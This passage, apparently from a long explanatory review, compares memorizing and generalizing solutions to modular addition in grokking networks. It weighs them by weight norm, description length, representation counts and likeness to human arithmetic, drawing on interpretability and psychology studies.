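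In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect this directly to minimum description length. They prove that a two-part message can transmit a model and n examples while being only about λ log n longer than the message of a sender who already knew the true pattern. In this code, a function has a shorter name if a larger share of the possible weight settings comes close to producing it. The network's design therefore determines the code, so the same function can be simple for one design and complex for another. For the 3,830 training pairs, each unit of λ would add about 12 bits.

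The proof assumes independent samples and applies as their number grows without limit, but modular addition has only 12,769 possible pairs. Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with higher estimated coefficients tended to be less compressible, and when compression was done by rounding, the relation was nearly linear over much of training. These results support using the coefficient to measure description length in general, but they do not rank the two solutions for addition.

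*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) made that comparison at small moduli. The estimated coefficient grew in proportion to the modulus p in networks that generalized, and roughly in proportion to p² in networks that memorized, which is also how the number of stored answers grows. For moduli up to 25, the memorizing networks' coefficient nearly equalled the number of memorized examples, apart from a constant offset. Memorizing networks had a higher coefficient than generalizing networks of the same design.

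Their memorizing networks learned a random operation that gave the same answer in either order, so these results don't show what it takes to memorize true sums. The pattern was also less clear at moduli above 25. Panickssery and Vaintrob attribute this to the size of their networks, which may have been too small to store that many answers.

They also found that the coefficient hardly depended on how many circles a generalizing network used. At the largest modulus they tried, these networks used 4 to 7 circles, but their coefficients stayed within about 10% of one another. An explanation that names each frequency would get longer with every circle, so ranking generalizing solutions by the coefficient is different from ranking them by their number of parts.

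*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) tracks the coefficient during training, averaged over 100 runs of addition modulo 53 in a network with 1,024 neurons that square their inputs. Though calculated only from the training data, the coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs improved, so it was again lower for the generalizing solution.

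The formulas from Cullen and colleagues do not clearly give the same order. For this network, the memorizing solution's formula gives a coefficient between about 2,800 and 27,100, while the general formula for the generalizing solution gives about 80,900. The generalizing solution's coefficient drops below 27,100 only if the network effectively uses fewer than 344 distinct neurons. Cullen and colleagues allow for this possibility and treat their formula as a reference value, not an exact prediction.

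The two formulas also count different weights. The memorization formula assumes that the first layer stays fixed at its random starting values, so it counts only the output weights, while the generalization formula counts the weights in both layers. A fair comparison would have to treat both solutions as points in the same full network, as the measured curve does.

The final coefficient also depends on network width. Cullen and colleagues found that it grew in proportion to the number of neurons, even though networks of every width generalized. Panickssery and Vaintrob had found a weaker dependence on size. In either case, a wide generalizing network could have a higher coefficient than a narrow memorizing one, so an observer should compare solutions only within networks of the same design.

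### Scoring small blocks of weights

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) try to estimate Kolmogorov complexity more literally in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*. They sort the weights in each layer into four equal-sized groups by value, replace each weight with its group number, and cut the result into 4-by-4 blocks. Each distinct block gets a score from a catalogue based on the output of a huge number of small programs, and the more often these programs produce a block, the lower its score. Repeats of a block add only the logarithm of the number of times it occurs to the total.

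In a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97, the total score was high during memorization. It fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and was lowest at the end of training, after the network had generalized. Each group always contains a quarter of the weights, so shrinking all the weights by the same factor would not change the score. The fall therefore reflects a change in how the weights are arranged.

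But the score also depends on the order in which the network's neurons are listed. We can reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing any of the network's answers, but this changes which weights share a block. The method has no loss tolerance, so it includes noise that the network doesn't need.

Zhang and colleagues also built a simplified mathematical model in which memorizing has a complexity of about p²/2 and generalizing about p/2, or roughly 6,400 and 57 at p = 113. These values count non-zero terms, which they designed the model to penalize. They warn that the model is not a derivation of how transformers learn. It illustrates the expected order but is not independent evidence for it.

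### The length of an explanation

"It looks the answer up" is a shorter explanation than the Fourier account, which needs circles, frequencies, sines and cosines. If we ranked solutions by the length of the shortest true sentence about each, the memorizing solution would be lower. But nobody can work out 100 + 50 from that sentence without the table, which takes about 26,100 bits in the running example.

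The Fourier account can yield the answers in much less space than a table. In Python, an expression that adds the cosines of w(a + b − c) at the five key frequencies and picks the highest-scoring c takes about 80 characters, or 650 bits, if cosine and π are already available. This is about nine times as long as (a+b)%113, but that shorter expression describes only what the network computes and leaves out the circles. The table is longer than the Fourier expression once it stores more than about 95 answers. With 400 training pairs, the table takes about 2,700 bits, so the Fourier explanation is shorter even though weight norm favours memorizing at that size.

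The Fourier expression still leaves out how the neurons produce the cosines. Listing a frequency, a phase and a strength for each of the 512 neurons, with 8 bits for each phase and strength, adds about 9,400 bits. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) replace most of such a list with a single formula. They studied networks that add modulo 59 with constant attention, the design associated with the Pizza. They treat each neuron as a thin rectangle under a curve, so the sum of the neurons' outputs approximates the area under the curve, which is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)).

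Yip and colleagues measure an explanation by how much calculation someone needs to check the neurons' behaviour on every input. Without an explanation, the checker has to run all 3,481 pairs through the neurons, which takes roughly 228 million multiplications for each of the two tables of weights connecting the neurons to the rest of the network. Yip and colleagues count this brute-force check as a "null interpretation". With a good explanation, the checker examines the weights only once, so the work grows with the number of weights instead of that number multiplied by the number of pairs.

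Yip and colleagues' formula narrowly passes this test. In the main network, it limits the area approximation's error to at most 48% to 70% of the size of the correct result, depending on the frequency. The actual error, which they found by brute force, is only 3% to 5%. They say they do not fully understand why the neurons approximate the area so well. The neurons' phases cover the whole circle, but at one frequency the gaps between them vary by almost as much as the average gap, as they would if the phases were placed at random.

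The shorter Pizza formula also omits part of the computation that affects the output. It explains 86% of the variation in the main network's logits, while the Clock formula explains 98%, even though the network's design should favour the Pizza. Yip and colleagues trace the difference to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This wave raises the right answer's score on pairs where the Pizza formula would make it low. An explanation that includes the wave is longer but accounts for this behaviour.

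They also checked 150 other networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron used the same frequency for its input and output, as the account requires. These networks together had 358 key frequencies, and the actual errors were below 10% for 295 of them. The area formula is therefore a good explanation of many, but not all, networks of this design.

Memorization has no comparable formula, so the only known way to check a memorizing network is to run it on each pair. By Yip and colleagues' standard, it therefore has no compressed explanation. The generalizing solution has the shorter description, but this ranking partly depends on what researchers have discovered. Before Nanda and colleagues worked out the Fourier solution, researchers would have had to check both networks by brute force, and a future account of memorization could narrow the gap.

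## Ranking by number of representations

This measure ranks the solution with fewer distinct internal quantities lower, but the order of the two solutions can reverse depending on what counts as a quantity. A lookup table stores thousands of answers but computes nothing between the question and the answer. The Fourier algorithm stores no answers but computes several angles, so it has fewer quantities if stored answers count and more if only intermediate quantities do.

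### Stored associations

A stored association links one pair of numbers to one answer, such as 100 + 50 to 37. A lookup table for the running example has about 3,830 of them, or about 3,260 if it stores mirror-image pairs only once. The Fourier algorithm has none, because it computes every answer from angles.

The generalizing solution still has to store some things. The main network in *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) combines rearrangements of five objects, a task with a structure similar to modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues found that its first and last layers were memorized lookup tables. The first layer converts each rearrangement into the quantities the network computes with, and the last layer converts the result back into an answer.

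The running example also needs such tables, because its tokens are arbitrary and the network has to store circle positions for all 113 inputs and all 113 possible answers. That makes 226 entries of ten numbers each, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. Even if each number is counted separately, the total of 2,260 is smaller than the 3,830 answers the memorizing solution stores.

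The gap widens as p grows. If training uses 30% of the pairs, a lookup table has about 0.3p² entries, while the Fourier algorithm has 2p. With p fixed at 113, the lookup table has fewer entries only if the network trained on fewer than 226 pairs. At 400 pairs, the memorizing solution has the lower weight norm, but the generalizing one still has fewer entries.

### Kinds of intermediate quantity

A pure lookup goes from the pair to the answer in one step, so its explanation has no intermediate representations. The Fourier algorithm needs at least three kinds: the angle of a, the angle of b and the angle of their sum. The memorizing solution therefore has fewer representations. Counting each key frequency separately raises the Fourier total to 15 angles.

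An idealized table has no intermediate quantities, but a real memorizing network has hundreds, including the arbitrary neuron responses in Tian's account of memorization. Describing the network only as a table leaves these responses out. The Fourier explanation also leaves out how the neurons produce the angles, so the comparison treats both solutions alike, but this level of description hides most of what a memorizing network does.

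### Internal dimensions

The running example's five key frequencies take up ten internal dimensions, two for each. Removing these ten dimensions raised the network's loss above that of uniform guessing. The embedding also has a sixth, barely used frequency, and counting it would give twelve dimensions.

In mathematics, a representation is a rule that assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying two matrices matches combining the two elements. Chughtai and colleagues point out that each key frequency is one representation, which would give the running example a count of five instead of ten. The difference is larger for rearrangements, where their main network used two representations that together occupied 17 dimensions of its embedding. However, the count of two depends on a disputed account of the algorithm. According to McCracken and colleagues, later researchers trained networks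 under the same conditions and explained them by cosets instead.

Suppose the memorizing solution is an idealized table that gives the right answer a logit of 1 and every other answer a logit of 0. The 113 possible patterns of logits are independent, so a network needs 113 dimensions to produce them exactly. The generalizing solution has a lower count of ten.

A real memorizing network could use fewer than 113 dimensions, because it only has to give the right answer the highest logit by a sufficient margin. In principle, it could place all 113 answers on one circle and use two dimensions, but it would then need very large logits. DeMoss and colleagues' compression results, which depend partly on how many strong patterns the weight tables contain, suggest that memorizing takes more dimensions than generalizing, but they do not give a number.

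### How many frequencies a network needs

The number of dimensions in the generalizing solution depends on how many frequencies it uses, each of which places the answers on a circle. One circle leaves too small a margin between neighbouring answers, and McCracken and colleagues calculate how many circles are enough. A wrong answer is a serious competitor only if it is close to the right one on most of the circles. Suppose a wrong answer has a one in ten chance of being close on any one circle. When p is 113, there are 112 wrong answers, of which about 11 would be close on one circle, one on both of two circles, and 0.1 on all of three. Each added circle divides the number of competitors by ten, so the number of circles needed grows with the logarithm of p.

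Their theorem makes this precise for m frequencies chosen at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer scores more than δm above every other answer if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For an even chance (ρ = ½) of a margin of a quarter per frequency (δ = ¼), this reduces to m > 1.31 ln p. Seven frequencies are enough for p = 113, ten for p = 1,000, and 19 for p = 1,000,000.

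The theorem gives a sufficient number of frequencies, but a network may need fewer because it can do better than choosing them at random. With equal weights, the running example's five frequencies put the right answer 2.41 above the next-highest answer, or 0.48 per frequency. The theorem requires 11 frequencies to guarantee that margin with the same probability.

McCracken and colleagues also counted the frequencies in trained networks of three designs, including the two associated with the Clock and the Pizza. The moduli varied over several orders of magnitude and included primes and composites. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely. Single-frequency solutions were rare and appeared only at the edge of the range of training settings.

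This growth does not hold for every network design. A network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding typically uses all the available frequencies. For example, the modulo 23 network of He and colleagues used all 11, with roughly equal numbers of neurons for each. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer cuts the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. At p = 113, a network that uses all 56 frequencies has 112 internal dimensions, almost the same as the idealized lookup table. The generalizing solution's advantage by this count therefore comes from using few frequencies, not from generalizing as such.

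Counting frequencies also requires choosing an order for the numbers. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, measured what share of the frequencies had more than half the strength of the strongest one. In their modulo-97 transformers, addition used few frequencies and multiplication used all of them about equally. But *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports that networks turn multiplication into addition of exponents. A cosine and sine that are regular when the numbers are listed by exponent have the same combined strength at every frequency when the numbers are listed in ordinary order. The same multiplying network can therefore appear to use a few frequencies or all of them, depending on how the numbers are listed.

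### Neurons in use

Nanda et al. assign 44 of the running example's single-frequency neurons to frequency 14. Together, these neurons supply one cosine and one sine. He et al. compare the neurons in their own network to voters whose errors cancel in the total. The number of neurons can therefore change while the algorithm stays the same.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two layers of 256 neurons to add modulo 31, using 60% of the pairs. To measure how many neurons in the first layer took part, they calculated the norm of each neuron's outgoing weights. The effective neuron count is the square of the sum of these norms, divided by the sum of their squares. Four neurons with equal norms count as four, while norms of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 64/22, or about 2.9.

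With ordinary training, the effective count was about 154, and roughly 84 of the 256 neurons had almost no outgoing weight. Ordinary training gives some neurons much larger corrections than others. Sager and colleagues changed the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, so that the corrections were the same size for every neuron in the layer but kept their original directions. The effective count rose to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. In layers of 2,048 neurons, the count was 332 with ordinary training and 2,046 with the modified rule.

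How far the computation spreads depends on the balance between corrections and weight decay. A neuron that receives small corrections cannot restore the weight that decay removes, so it shrinks. When Sager and colleagues left the corrections unchanged and made each neuron's decay proportional to them, the computation spread out just as far. When they equalized the corrections but adjusted the decay by the same factor, the computation stayed concentrated.

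They also applied the new rule to a network that had already generalized. Its effective neuron count rose from about 154 to more than 243 within 300 epochs, and its test accuracy stayed above 98%. If neurons are representations, the network gained about 90 representations while giving almost the same answers.

The count also depends on how researchers measure a neuron's contribution. These are the results for 256 neurons:

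| Way of counting | Ordinary training | Equal corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weights | 154 | 254 |
| Outgoing weights multiplied by activity | 88 | 208 |
| Effect of removing each neuron on the right answer's logit | 108 | 205 |
| Neurons left after pruning to 95% test accuracy | 70 | 155 |

For the last row, Sager and colleagues repeatedly removed the neuron whose removal least harmed performance on the training pairs. The computation often needed far fewer neurons than the outgoing weights suggested. With AdamW, the training method used in the running example, the effective count was about 238, but 77 neurons were enough. Equal outgoing weights therefore do not show that the computation needs every neuron.

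There is some evidence that all these networks run the same algorithm, but they fit it less closely than the running example does. The cosines of w(a + b − c) explained 57% of the variation in the logits after ordinary training and 42% with equal corrections, compared with 95% in the running example. Even so, these cosines alone gave the right answer for every unseen pair, and adding the Pizza's formula hardly improved the fit. The frequencies also differed slightly. With only its eight strongest frequencies, the ordinary network kept 97% accuracy and the equalized one 86%, so equal corrections spread the computation over more frequencies as well as more neurons.

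The evidence about memorization is weaker. When the ordinary networks had just fitted their training pairs, their effective count was about 255. By the time they reached 95% test accuracy, it had fallen to between 151 and 172. The higher count could mean that memorizing takes more neurons, but it may also mean that weight decay had not yet shrunk the unneeded ones. The effective count is also about 255 before training, because each neuron starts with 256 random outgoing weights and the norms therefore differ by only about 4%.

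### Whether a lookup table represents anything

Someone could object that a lookup-like network contains no representations, because a representation stands for something and takes part in further computation, while a table entry only triggers an answer. The memorizing solution would then have zero representations, whatever unit is counted, and always fewer than the generalizing solution.

One reply is that the network uses information carried by the stored pairs. When Doshi and colleagues removed the neurons that followed no single frequency, their network stopped giving the random answers it had memorized but still gave the true sums. An explanation in which those neurons store no information could not account for this change.

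If retrieval from a table disqualified a quantity, as the objection assumes, the generalizing network's angles would not count either. Its embedding is a table that links the token for 100 to a position on each circle, and this link is as arbitrary as the one between a pair and its answer.

The objector is right that the network uses an angle differently from a stored answer. The angle for 100 helps answer all 225 pairs that contain 100, because the network combines it with the angle for the other number. The stored answer to 100 + 50 helps with only that pair, or with two pairs if the network ignores order. This difference justifies separating stored answers from reusable quantities. But if stored answers count for nothing, a large enough table has zero representations whatever the task, and the measure favours memorization regardless of what is inside the network. The reply to the objection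 shows that the network stores information, but if each neuron contributes to many answers, the network may not contain 3,830 separate items to count.

### Reasons for choosing a unit

One advantage of counting internal dimensions is that researchers can test them by ablation, removing a direction and checking whether the answers change. This excludes quantities that are present but unused, such as the sixth frequency in the embedding. Removing single neurons is a poorer test because other neurons at the same frequency can compensate.

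Ranking by reuse across inputs favours angles or frequencies. It distinguishes a quantity used in hundreds of sums from an answer used in only one, and it counts 44 neurons that supply the same angle as one part of the algorithm.

If the standard is what an explanation has to name, the unit to count depends on what the explanation is for. Morgan's canon concerns the processes that an observer credits to an animal. For a network, the closest match is kinds of intermediate quantity, since "it looks up the answer" credits the network with less than "it finds two angles and adds them". An observer who wants to derive the answers also has to name the contents of the lookup table, so stored associations are then the better unit.

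The case for counting neurons as representations is the weakest, because the number of neurons can nearly double when researchers change the learning rule, even though the explanation of how the network adds stays the same.

### The ranking in each unit

The neuron counts below come from the networks that add modulo 31. All the others are for the running example.

| Unit | Memorizing | Generalizing | Lower |
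|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers to pairs | About 3,830 | 0 | Generalizing |
| All table entries | About 3,830 | 226 | Generalizing |
| Kinds of intermediate quantity | 0 for a pure lookup table | At least 3 | Memorizing |
| Internal dimensions | 113 for an idealized table | 10 | Generalizing |
| Effective neurons, ordinary training | About 255 | 151–172 | Generalizing, on weak evidence |
| Effective neurons, equal corrections | Unknown | 254 | Undecided |

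## Ranking by likeness to human thinking

This measure ranks a solution higher the more it resembles the way a person would do the same sum. We can compare either the steps or the kind of process, meaning whether the answer is recalled or calculated. The two comparisons give opposite rankings on the training pairs. The generalizing solution ranks higher if we compare steps, because it shares some of them with clock arithmetic, which people use. But people who have practised a sum many times usually recall its answer, so the memorizing solution ranks higher if we compare the kind of process.

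### How practice turns calculation into recall

The psychologist Gordon Logan studied this change with alphabet arithmetic, in which A + 2 = C because C is two letters after A. Adults know the alphabet but have not memorized such sums, so at first they count through the letters.

Logan and Klapp (1991), in *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, trained adults on 40 of these facts, using ten letters and the numbers 2 to 5. They judged true and false equations, seeing each one 72 times over 12 sessions. People new to the task typically need an extra 0.4 to 0.5 seconds for each letter they count, but by the end of training, adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2. In a thirteenth session, Logan and Klapp switched to letters from the other half of the alphabet. The extra time per letter went back up to about 0.4 seconds, which showed that the training had not made people faster at counting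 through letters in general.

Logan's explanation, the instance theory of 1988, is that memory stores a separate trace of every encounter with a problem. When the problem comes up again, the person starts calculating and retrieving the stored traces at the same time, and uses whichever answer comes first. Calculation doesn't get faster, but with more traces, one is more likely to be retrieved before the calculation finishes. In Logan's simulations, calculation finished first only 21% of the time after 16 encounters and 16% after 32.

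Some participants also memorized on purpose. They found adding 5 the hardest and made up mnemonics for it. Logan, who tried the task himself, remembered E + 5 = J through the name of the psychologist E. J. Gibson. The participants' times on the problems that added 5 began to fall faster after about 24 presentations. Logan acknowledged that the theory in its strict form does not predict this change.

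Some psychologists do not accept that recall replaces counting. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, argue that adults may solve small additions by fast, automatic counting. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (2023) supports this view with brain imaging. Logan and Klapp's thirteenth session does not rule out automatic counting, because people could have become fast at counting through only the ten letters they had practised.

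Other evidence favours recall. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe an experiment by Rabinowitz and Goldberg in which people who had practised just a few alphabet sums were also quick at solving them in reverse. Someone who remembers that D + 3 = G can use it to find G − 3, but practice at counting forwards should help little with counting backwards.

### Practised problems in modular arithmetic

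Beilock (2003), in *When Performance Fails*, studied the same change in modular arithmetic. Her participants judged whether statements such as 51 ≡ 19 (mod 4) were true. This one is true because 4 divides the difference between 51 and 19, which is 32. The subtraction requires borrowing, so a person has to hold intermediate results in working memory, the limited store for information in current use.

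In one experiment, 20 students practised 12 such problems 48 times each. Beilock tested them before and after, both normally and under pressure. To create pressure, she filmed them and told them that they and a partner would each receive $5 only if they improved. These are the results under pressure, where the problems before practice were new ones of the same kinds:

| Problems | Time before practice | Time after practice | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
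|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 2.26 s | 0.91 s | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Double digits with borrowing | 6.72 s | 0.99 s | 72.5% | 98.8% |

Before practice, pressure lowered accuracy on the borrowing problems from 91% to 72.5% but did not affect the single-digit ones. Beilock argues that worry takes up working memory, which leaves less for a long calculation. After practice, the borrowing problems took about as long as the single-digit ones and pressure no longer lowered accuracy on them, as we would expect if people recalled the answers.

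Another experiment tested whether practice with the method was enough. Over three days, 22 students solved 810 problems, including ten that came up 50 times each. Pressure still harmed performance on difficult problems that the students had not practised heavily. General practice had therefore not freed them from calculating, and repeating the particular problem mattered. DeCaro, Rotar and colleagues (2010) report the same pattern across several studies.

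Even on new problems, people do not always follow the full procedure. Beilock and DeCaro (2007) found that whether people use the full procedure or a shortcut depends on their working memory. One possible shortcut for 51 ≡ 18 (mod 4) is to notice that the difference must be odd, so 4 cannot divide it.

Unlike the running example, Beilock's task had participants subtract and divide, used a small modulus, and only required them to answer true or false. Remembering 12 such answers is far easier than remembering 3,830 answers, each chosen from 113 possibilities.

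### Why grokking runs in the opposite order

With practice, people move from calculating answers to recalling them, while the network in the running example moves from memorizing to calculating. But Logan and Klapp's participants already knew how to count through the alphabet, and Beilock's received instructions before they began. The network gets only examples, so it has no rule to start from. The order may depend on whether the learner starts with a rule, rather than on whether it is a person or a network.

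Ungrokking, in which Varma and colleagues' generalizing networks switched to memorizing, matches the human experiments more closely. In both, a learner that can already calculate repeats a few problems until it relies on stored answers.

Even here, the outcomes differ: Logan and Klapp's participants could still count when the letters changed, but the networks' accuracy on other sums fell to nearly zero. The causes differ too. In instance theory, people come to rely on recall because it is faster. A network performs the same number of operations for every sum, so recall saves no time, and Varma and colleagues attribute the change to weight norm instead.

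### People and networks learning from the same examples

A fairer comparison gives people and neural networks the same examples without telling them the rule. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) did this with 530 people and with transformers in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*. The learners had to respond to a query at the end of a sequence, and could either apply a rule from the sequence or recall an answer from earlier training.

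Varied examples led both people and transformers to use the rule, and repeated examples led both to rely on memory. A balanced mixture allowed both strategies. This resembles the effect of training set size on modular addition, where networks memorize small sets and generalize from larger ones. However, the transformers in this study found the rule in the current sequence, while networks trained on modular addition store the generalizing solution in their weights.

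A network can also match the timing of human learning. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (2023) compares people and small networks on a task in which people have sudden insights. The networks had noise in their training steps and regularization on some of their weights. Some people and some networks, but not all, improved suddenly after a delay.

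Neither study shows that people and networks carry out the same computation. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out, a network may reach human-like performance in a completely different way. The July 2026 review *Linguistics and human brain* likewise describes the direct evidence for shared mechanisms as limited. For modular addition, we can compare the network's steps with a person's, because researchers have worked out the network's algorithm.

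### Clock arithmetic at school and in the network

Children use modular addition when they learn to tell the time, since five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the same picture for addition modulo 7. The generalizing solution also adds by moving round a circle, and a teacher could explain this much of the algorithm to a child.

The likeness ends with the details:

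- **Order of the numbers.** On a school clock, 1 comes straight after 0. On the network's clock at frequency 14, going from 0 to 1 takes 14 steps of 1/113 of a turn, and the number one step clockwise from 0 is 105. At frequency 35, it is 42.
- **Number of clocks.** A child uses one clock, but the network in the running example uses five at once.
- **Reading the answer.** A child looks at where the hand stops. The network gives all 113 numbers a score on every clock, adds the scores and picks the highest total.
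- **Effort.** Counting forward 50 hours takes a child longer than counting forward 2. The network does both in the same number of operations.

To add 100 and 50 modulo 113, most adults would get 150, see that it is too large, and subtract 113, rather than picture a clock with 113 hours. The network never produces 150, so its algorithm is closer to the clock picture used to teach modular addition than to the usual way of doing it. The Pizza algorithm is further from both because it uses the midpoint between two numbers, which has no counterpart in ordinary clock arithmetic.

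Which problems are hard may also differ between people and networks. *NeuralGrok* (2025) notes that people consider modular addition simpler than modular multiplication, but that such judgments may not apply to networks. To multiply 100 by 50 modulo 113, a person has to reduce 5,000 to 28. Multiplication need not be harder for a network that turns it into addition of exponents.

### Why Fourier features suit these inputs

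The algorithm looks strange partly because we think of the inputs as numbers. In *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical 'naturalness' of the Nanda—Lieberum addition modulo*, Becker-Kahn argues that describing the network as receiving a and b is misleading, because it receives only their tokens, each a list of zeros with a single 1.

With inputs in this form, modular addition is an operation that mathematicians call convolution. Let f be the list for a and g the list for b. Their convolution is a new list whose entry at position c is

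(f ∗ g)(c) = Σₓ f(x) g(c − x),

where x runs over all 113 positions and subtraction is modulo 113. Since f(x) is zero unless x = a, only the term g(c − a) remains. It equals 1 only if c − a = b, so the new list has its single 1 at a + b, which is the right answer.

The Fourier transform rewrites a list as a combination of waves. It turns convolution, which mixes all the positions, into one multiplication for each frequency. At the frequency w = 2πk/113, the transform of the list for a is e^(−iwa), where i is the square root of −1, and the transform of the list for b is e^(−iwb). Their product is e^(−iw(a + b)), the transform of the list for the answer. This multiplication is the angle addition in the network's algorithm, written with complex numbers instead of sines and cosines.

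Becker-Kahn adds that the Fourier basis is essentially the only one that simplifies every convolution in this way, making the operation "uniquely easy to do using matrix multiplications". *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) reports a related result for a wider class of tasks, in which networks complete the multiplication table of a group (a set whose elements combine in a suitably regular way). For each task, the internal subspace that the network needs is essentially unique, and researchers can compute it before training. Starting training from that subspace cut the median time to grokking from 64,050 steps to 150. Networks that could not use the subspace did not generalize.

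These arguments are good reasons to expect waves from a network with such inputs, but they do not explain why the running example uses only five of the 56 available frequencies, or how ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication. Becker-Kahn also calls the judgment of naturalness subjective.

An algorithm can be mathematically natural without resembling human thinking. People see 100 as three digits with a known size, and the procedures they learn depend on both. An experiment closer to the network's conditions would give people 113 unfamiliar symbols and a partly filled table. If they discovered the rule, they would probably put the symbols in order and count, which the network does not need to do.

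### A test based on errors

Researchers can also compare people and networks by their errors. Both solutions answer the training pairs correctly, but the network assigns a logit to every possible answer. For each pair, researchers can therefore take the wrong answer with the highest logit and measure its distance from the right answer modulo 113.

If a network relies mainly on frequency 14, its second most likely answer should be 8 away from the right one, because numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on that frequency's clock. Suppose the logits are 100 times the cosine at frequency 14. For 100 + 50 mod 113, the right answer, 37, has a probability of about 22%, while 29 and 45 have about 19% each and 21 and 53 about 12% each. A little noise could make the network answer 45.

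The distance to the runner-up is 42 for frequency 35, 11 for 41, 35 for 42 and 50 for 52. When all five frequencies have equal weight, it is 16, so researchers have to calculate the expected distance from the frequencies a network uses. A network that follows the Clock formula should show the same distance on every pair. In a Pizza network with several frequencies, the distance can change with a − b, because the balance between the frequencies changes.

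A lookup table should show no preferred distance. Its runner-up for 100 + 50 might come from another stored pair that contains 100, but the other number in that pair could be anything, because the tokens are arbitrary and 51 is no more like 50 than 90 is. By chance, about 68 of the 3,830 runner-ups would be 8 away in either direction, whereas all of them would be in a network that used only frequency 14.

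People's errors follow other patterns. In Beilock's experiment, they were concentrated on problems that required borrowing. Studies cited in *The arithmetic problem size effect in children* report that people checking a proposed answer are also influenced by whether it is plausible and whether it is correctly odd or even. Avancini, Galfano and Szűcs (2014), in *Dissociation between arithmetic relatedness and distance effects is modulated by task properties*, recorded the brain's electrical responses to proposed answers. The responses varied with how close a wrong answer was to the right one and whether it was arithmetically related to the problem, and these effects depended on the task.

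None of these studies used addition modulo 113, but they suggest which mistakes to expect from people. For 100 + 50, where the correct answer is 37, a person might answer 150 after forgetting to subtract 113, 47 after forgetting to borrow, or 38 after miscounting by one. They might also reject 37 because they expect two even numbers to have an even sum. A network that relied on frequency 14 would be unlikely to make these mistakes. It cannot answer 150, and at that frequency 38 scores 0.71 and 47 scores 0.07, while the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998.

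### The ranking under each comparison

The memorizing solution ranks lower if we compare the steps. The generalizing solution uses rotation around a circle, as clock arithmetic does, while the memorizing solution shares no known steps with human recall. In instance theory, each encounter leaves a separate trace in human memory, but in Tian's account of how networks memorize, all the answers share the same neurons. The margin is small, and it could disappear if researchers worked out how networks memorize, or if human memory turned out to rely on shared connections too.

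If we compare the kind of process, the ranking depends on how much practice the person has had. Someone who sees 100 + 50 modulo 113 for the first time has to calculate the answer, so memorizing would be the less human-like process. But by the end of its memorization phase, the network in the running example has been trained on every training pair about 1,400 times. About 50 repetitions were enough for Beilock's students to answer as if from memory. A person with as much practice as the network would probably recall the answers, so the generalizing solution ranks lower.

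This conclusion goes far beyond the human evidence. Logan and Klapp trained people on 40 facts, and Beilock trained them on 12. Repeating all 3,830 training pairs 50 times would take about 400 sessions at Logan and Klapp's rate of 480 trials per session. So many similar facts might also interfere with one another.

Rote recall can be human-like and still rank low on Morgan's scale, because the scale orders processes by their evolutionary development. People have the higher processes but keep the lower ones, so a process isn't higher just because people use it. Someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 relies on association, as Morgan's dog did when it learned to lift the latch.

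An observer who uses this measure to guard against anthropomorphism should count only likeness to processes that people have and most other animals lack. Calculating by a rule is more likely to be such a process than recalling a practised answer. The memorizing solution therefore ranks lower by this narrower standard, even when a well-practised person would also answer from memory.

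## Reaching a verdict when the measures disagree

Once the number of training pairs is fixed, weight norm gives a single order for the two solutions. With the other three measures, the order depends on what the observer describes, counts or compares. These are the verdicts for the running example, which has about 3,830 training pairs:

| Measure | What the observer compares | Lower solution | What the verdict depends on |
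|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Norm at equal logits | Generalizing | A training set well above the critical size. Well below it, memorizing is lower. |
| Description length | Training answers | Neither | Both solutions give the same answers. |
| Description length | Compressed weights | Generalizing | A code that removes noise first, and networks of the same design. |
| Description length | Explanations | Generalizing | The reader must be able to derive the answers. If naming the process is enough, memorizing is lower. |
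| Number of representations | Stored answers | Generalizing | More than 226 training pairs, if the generalizing network's own tables count. |
| Number of representations | Internal dimensions | Generalizing | A network that uses few frequencies. |
| Number of representations | Kinds of intermediate quantity | Memorizing | A memorizing solution that is a pure lookup table. |
| Likeness to human thinking | Steps | Memorizing | No known steps in common between network and human memory. |
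| Likeness to human thinking | Recall or calculation | Generalizing | A person who has practised the sums. For a beginner, memorizing is lower. |
| Likeness to human thinking | Processes that few animals share | Memorizing | Rule-following being rarer among animals than recall. |

### Whether the evidence already decides

An observer needs to rank the two explanations only if both fit the evidence equally well. Both fit the training pairs, but a single unseen pair can distinguish them. Suppose neither 20 + 30 nor 30 + 20 was in the training set. A network with the generalizing solution answers 50, while a network that only memorizes would answer 50 about once in 113 times. If the observer at first thought memorizing was ten times as likely as generalizing, a right answer should lead them to think generalizing is about eleven times as likely as memorizing.

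The observer doesn't have to know which pairs the network trained on. A network that only memorizes a random 30% of the table gets a randomly chosen pair right about 31% of the time. It would get ten in a row right about once in 138,000 attempts, or about once in 770 if it ignores the order of the numbers in a pair.

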